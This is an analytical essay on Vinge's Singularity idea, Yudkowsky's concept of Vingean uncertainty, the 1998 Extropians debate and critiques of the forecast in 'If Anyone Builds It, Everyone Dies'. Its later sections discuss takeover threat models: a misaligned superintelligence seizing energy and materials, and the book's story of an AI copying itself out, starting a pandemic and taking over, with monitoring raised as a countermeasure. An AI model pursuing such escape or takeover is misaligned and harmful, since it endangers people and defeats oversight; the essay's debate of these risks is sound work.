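Members of the Extropians list also argued about Vinge's idea in detail. On the day of Yudkowsky's library post, the programmer Hal Finney was discussing Vinge's claims about timing with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky could hardly have stayed on the list for long without coming across the Singularity. He may have joined only because he had read Vinge, in which case the list is no evidence of what would have happened if he hadn't. But he had grown up with Regis's book about people like these, so he had another reason to look for them.

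Two other enthusiasts described how they came to the idea in an email exchange of August 2001. Josh Cahoon felt that he had thought of it by himself, and was surprised to find an organisation based on it. Dan Clemmensen replied that he had read "True Names" in 1980 and immediately started thinking in those terms. He read *Marooned in Realtime* in the year it came out. Yet he didn't think about when the Singularity might happen until 1995, when he got an internet connection at home and found the website of Anders Sandberg, another Extropian. After that he expected to live through it, and thought it "highly likely before 2006". He had read both books years before the idea affected his own plans. Two people are a small sample, and the exchange leaves out the many readers who enjoyed Vinge's stories but never took up the idea.

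Clemmensen also put his reading a year before the novella was published. He may be right that the book affected him and wrong about when he read it. The same could be true of Yudkowsky, who warns in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that we reconstruct a memory every time we recall it. His accounts of 1998 and 2008 agree that he decided instantly. He also says in that essay that he finds his old writing too painful to reread, so he probably didn't copy the second account from the first, though he may have been remembering the story as he had told it before. Even if he remembered the reading perfectly, that would show only what he thought at the time, not what he would have thought a year later if he hadn't read the book. A dated statement of his plans from 1995 would show how far they had to change, but none has come to light.

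Without the book, Yudkowsky would probably have taken up the same project within a year or two, through Vinge's essay or the list, and there is little evidence to the contrary. The book probably determined when he started. It had less influence on his concern with the danger, which came from working on the project and finding out what was wrong with it.

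## Does superintelligence make the future unpredictable, as Vinge said?

Superintelligence makes the future unpredictable only in part. Yudkowsky still agrees with Vinge that nobody can say exactly what a much smarter mind will do. But Vinge also wrote on page 47 that the world would "pass beyond our understanding", and Yudkowsky came to reject this. He argues that people can sometimes predict what outcome a smarter mind will reach without knowing how it will get there.

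### The step that fails

In its strongest form, Vinge's claim amounts to this argument:

1. Anyone who could predict exactly what a smarter mind would do in some domain could do the same thing, and would be as capable as that mind in that domain.
2. We are less capable than it is.
3. So we can't predict exactly what it will do.
4. What it does will shape the future.
5. So we can't predict anything about that future.

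The first three steps hold, with small qualifications. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky largely wrote, restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, an adult can already work out the best move in every position, so a smarter mind could not surprise him with a better one. One reader of the page objected that a person with pencil and paper could predict a chess program's moves by working through its calculations. That is true in principle but would take impossibly long, so the first step must refer to predicting unaided and in time.

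The argument fails at the last step. Someone who doesn't know what an agent will do may still know what it is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. In his October 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

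One commenter thought there was nothing strange about this. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you know how warm the room will be next week, but not when the heating will come on. The comparison shows that a result can be predictable without superior intelligence, as long as something keeps correcting its course towards that result.

### A game against a champion

Suppose a beginner plays Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and tries to guess his moves. White has 20 legal moves at the start, so a beginner with no idea would give each a 5% chance. Guessing gets easier later, when some moves are forced and others are plainly bad. *Oracle*, an article about programs that imitate human players, reports that a program called Maia predicts about 52% of amateurs' moves. A beginner would probably predict fewer of Kasparov's moves, perhaps 30%.

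At 30% a move, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is 0.3⁴⁰, or about one in 10²¹. Even at Maia's rate it would be about four in a trillion. (This treats each guess as independent, which is only roughly right.)

The winner is much easier to predict. Chess federations rate players by the Elo system, which gives the stronger player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the difference in ratings and a draw counts as half a point. If the beginner is rated 1,200 and Kasparov 2,800, Kasparov's expected score is 0.9999. The formula is unreliable when ratings are this far apart, but anyone would put his chance of winning well above 99%.

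In Yudkowsky's own, harder example, Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky admits that he would guess the same move for either player in any position, so his belief that Kasparov is better is a belief about how the game will end. He should also hold it less firmly, because a lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of only 0.76. The size of the gap matters for machines too, so a prediction that is safe for a vast superintelligence may not be safe for a machine slightly better than people.

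### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky uses the term Vingean uncertainty for this state of mind, in which we are less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of their final outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* begins with the passage from page 47. In that passage, Vinge also gives the opening of Campbell's rejection letter, in nearly the same words as Ramshackle Vampire.

The same page has a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. You write down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. In any position, you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

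For example, suppose that in each of ten positions only one of the 20 legal moves avoids defeat. You can't tell which, so you give each move a 5% chance, whoever is playing. Deep Blue finds the right move nearly every time, while RandomBlue finds it one time in 20, so RandomBlue's chance of finding all ten is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. You know Deep Blue will choose a good move, but you lack the computing power to work out which one.

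Surprises also affect the two predictions differently. A move that looks poor to you is probably better than you realised if Deep Blue played it, because Deep Blue rated it above all the alternatives, but it probably is poor if RandomBlue played it. Yudkowsky wrote in *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of his 2008 essays, that the more a stronger player's move surprised him, the more confident he became that he would lose.

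### What the Extropians made of it in 1998

Ten years earlier, members of the Extropians list had found the same weakness in Vinge's claim. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The list then held an open discussion from 6 to 20 September. Yudkowsky posted his story about the library copy on the second day, which may be why he quoted the page so exactly.

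Hal Finney argued that we might predict some simple things about greater minds without following their thoughts. He objected to the popular comparison between humans facing a superintelligence and insects facing humans, which is unfair because insects don't understand anything, including us. Finney asked instead whether an insect's simple model of the world works when people are in it. A butterfly avoids large animals, which serves it well because some people catch butterflies, and lice and cockroaches do even better.

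This refutes the claim that we can know nothing, but it is not very reassuring. The butterfly can use its rule to predict people at its own level of understanding and still not foresee that a farmer is about to plough the meadow and kill it.

Hanson thought the difference between people and goldfish, another of Vinge's comparisons, was a difference in kind, because goldfish can't think abstractly at all. People can, so he thought they should be able to understand a greater mind in general terms, if slowly. He believed the future gets gradually harder to see with distance, as in a fog, while Vinge thought a wall hid it. He also complained that clever people had stopped thinking any further because of the word "unknowable".

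Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong version. He described as "very credible" the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality from past progress and harder to understand. He had also come to take seriously the idea of a superhuman whose conscious mind was not much deeper than ours but drew on extraordinarily good intuition. He added that if the change came slowly, speculating about such minds would be "a matter of life and death".

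Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally, and turned to timing. Most people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginable in a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson pointed out that processors had become vastly faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress.

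Bostrom argued that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to steer it towards a good outcome, because no action can be expected to help. He thought that a superintelligence's values would largely determine what it did with the world, so anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal. His example was a machine whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches.

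Yudkowsky sided with Vinge, but impatiently. On 11 September he told Hanson that reading Vinge's idea had "transformed my life", and that he didn't think debate could alter such an immediate reaction. He considered the idea correct but too abstract to test without a specific design for an AI. He wrote of life after the Singularity that "nobody can find out short of doing it". In another message he said that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, and that Yudkowsky himself wanted to discuss Earth's Singularity, not Vinge's.

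He wasn't consistent about this. In his invited comment he refused to say what life would be like afterwards, yet he predicted that human civilisation would not survive. He was predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that would lead to it, years before he had a theory of why that might be reasonable.

### Three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky was tired of hearing people use "Singularity" for several ideas at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) published his essay "Three Major Singularity Schools" on its blog that September. In it, he gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

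| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change gets faster | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | You must be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
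| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make minds that are smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, until physical limits stop the process | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The strong claim about an intelligence explosion depends on a threshold. If each improvement leads on average to *r* others, one improvement produces a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … improvements, counting itself. When *r* is 0.9, the total is ten and the process dies out, but when *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no bound and only physical limits stop the process.

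Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims mostly conflict. Extending today's trend in computing to 2099, past the arrival of smarter minds, contradicts both of the other schools. Yudkowsky didn't spell out the conflict between his own school, which expects an intelligence explosion, and Vinge's. To expect an explosion, you have to predict that minds smarter than ours will use their intelligence to build smarter ones, which you can't do if such minds are absolutely unpredictable.

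In this essay he used Deep Blue to illustrate Vinge's strong claim. He did not refute the claim until a year later, in the essay about Kasparov and the airport.

### Why arguments about AI risk need it

Anyone who warns that a superintelligence could defeat humanity will be asked how. Any answer is a plan that a human thought of, and other humans can prepare for it. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an explainer on AI safety, says we could expect a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, to succeed, but couldn't predict its specific actions. If that is right, our failure to name a way for the superintelligence to win is not evidence that it lacks one.

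Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its moves to build a program that played chess better than they did. They still knew it would try to win, because they understood how it chose its moves. The designer of a superintelligence would similarly need to know the machine's goals.

The comparison with chess is weakest on goals. Everyone knows that Deep Blue's goal is to win, whereas Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have goals that nobody chose. He needs a further argument, and Arbital's page on Vingean uncertainty gives it using an imaginary alien machine. If you found cables in the machine that carried power efficiently, you could tell that its makers wanted energy without knowing what they wanted it for. Energy and materials are useful for almost any purpose, so Yudkowsky predicts that a superintelligence would take them and that people would lose what they need to live.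 That prediction might be correct, but it doesn't follow from uncertainty about what a superintelligence would do.

### Is he too confident?

Yudkowsky started with Vinge's premise, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he and Soares make a definite forecast that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that they compare a fight with superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalrymen couldn't have described the weapons that would kill them, but somebody who knew how far the technology had advanced could have predicted that they would lose.

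They answer the charge of overconfidence by saying they are confident about the outcome but not about the path. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes their image of AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. They say they "are not sure at all" whether the next rung is the fatal one.

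This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing about superintelligence is predictable, but it doesn't justify every number Yudkowsky has given. Kraus recalls Yudkowsky telling the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, and calls such confidence premature. Kraus thinks three questions are still open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a machine with the wrong goals would win, and what people will do before anyone builds one.

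For Roose to die this way, somebody has to build the machine, its goals have to be wrong, and it has to win. If each of these has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is 0.9³, or 73%. To reach 99.5%, they must average more than 99.8% each. The chess example supports a high figure only for the machine winning, and only if the sides start with equal pieces. A club player who starts a queen and two rooks ahead can beat a champion without foreseeing his moves. Kraus similarly says that intelligence is not the same as power, and suggests that tighter security and constant monitoring could deny a machine many of its options.

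Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues instead that a superintelligence trying to steer civilisation would be guessing much as human planners do, because markets, societies and ecosystems are too complex for anyone to forecast accurately. But a machine could correct its course as it went, as a driver takes another road when one is closed, so the objection would work best against a machine that had to plan everything in advance. It is also stronger where mistakes do serious harm or feedback is slow.

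Yudkowsky has a poor record of predicting the path technology will take. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though the reviewer adds that someone can be overconfident and still be right. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), points out that he expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has spent years in between. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also tells a detailed story in which an AI steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. The story is meant to make the danger concrete, and by the authors' own reasoning its details should turn out wrong.

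His defenders can say that Vingean uncertainty would lead us to expect errors about the path, but then those errors can't count in favour of his forecast either. We trust the prediction that Kasparov will win because he has beaten so many people. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity, so the case for its winning has to rest on theoretical arguments, such as those about the speed of computer chips and the number of copies a machine could make of itself. In *Book review* (2025), Peter McCluskey, who had taken part in the 1998 debate, recommends the book's first part to anyone who isn't yet worried, but finds the book overconfident in dismissing some ways of making AI safe.

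Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Collier's main objection is that this requires a sudden jump in ability, because if AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from each system before they build the next. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump, but she was not persuaded. This disagreement matters more than any of his missed dates. People who build AI in stages might be able to change its goals, unlike a beginner playing Kasparov, who can't change his opponent's goals between games.
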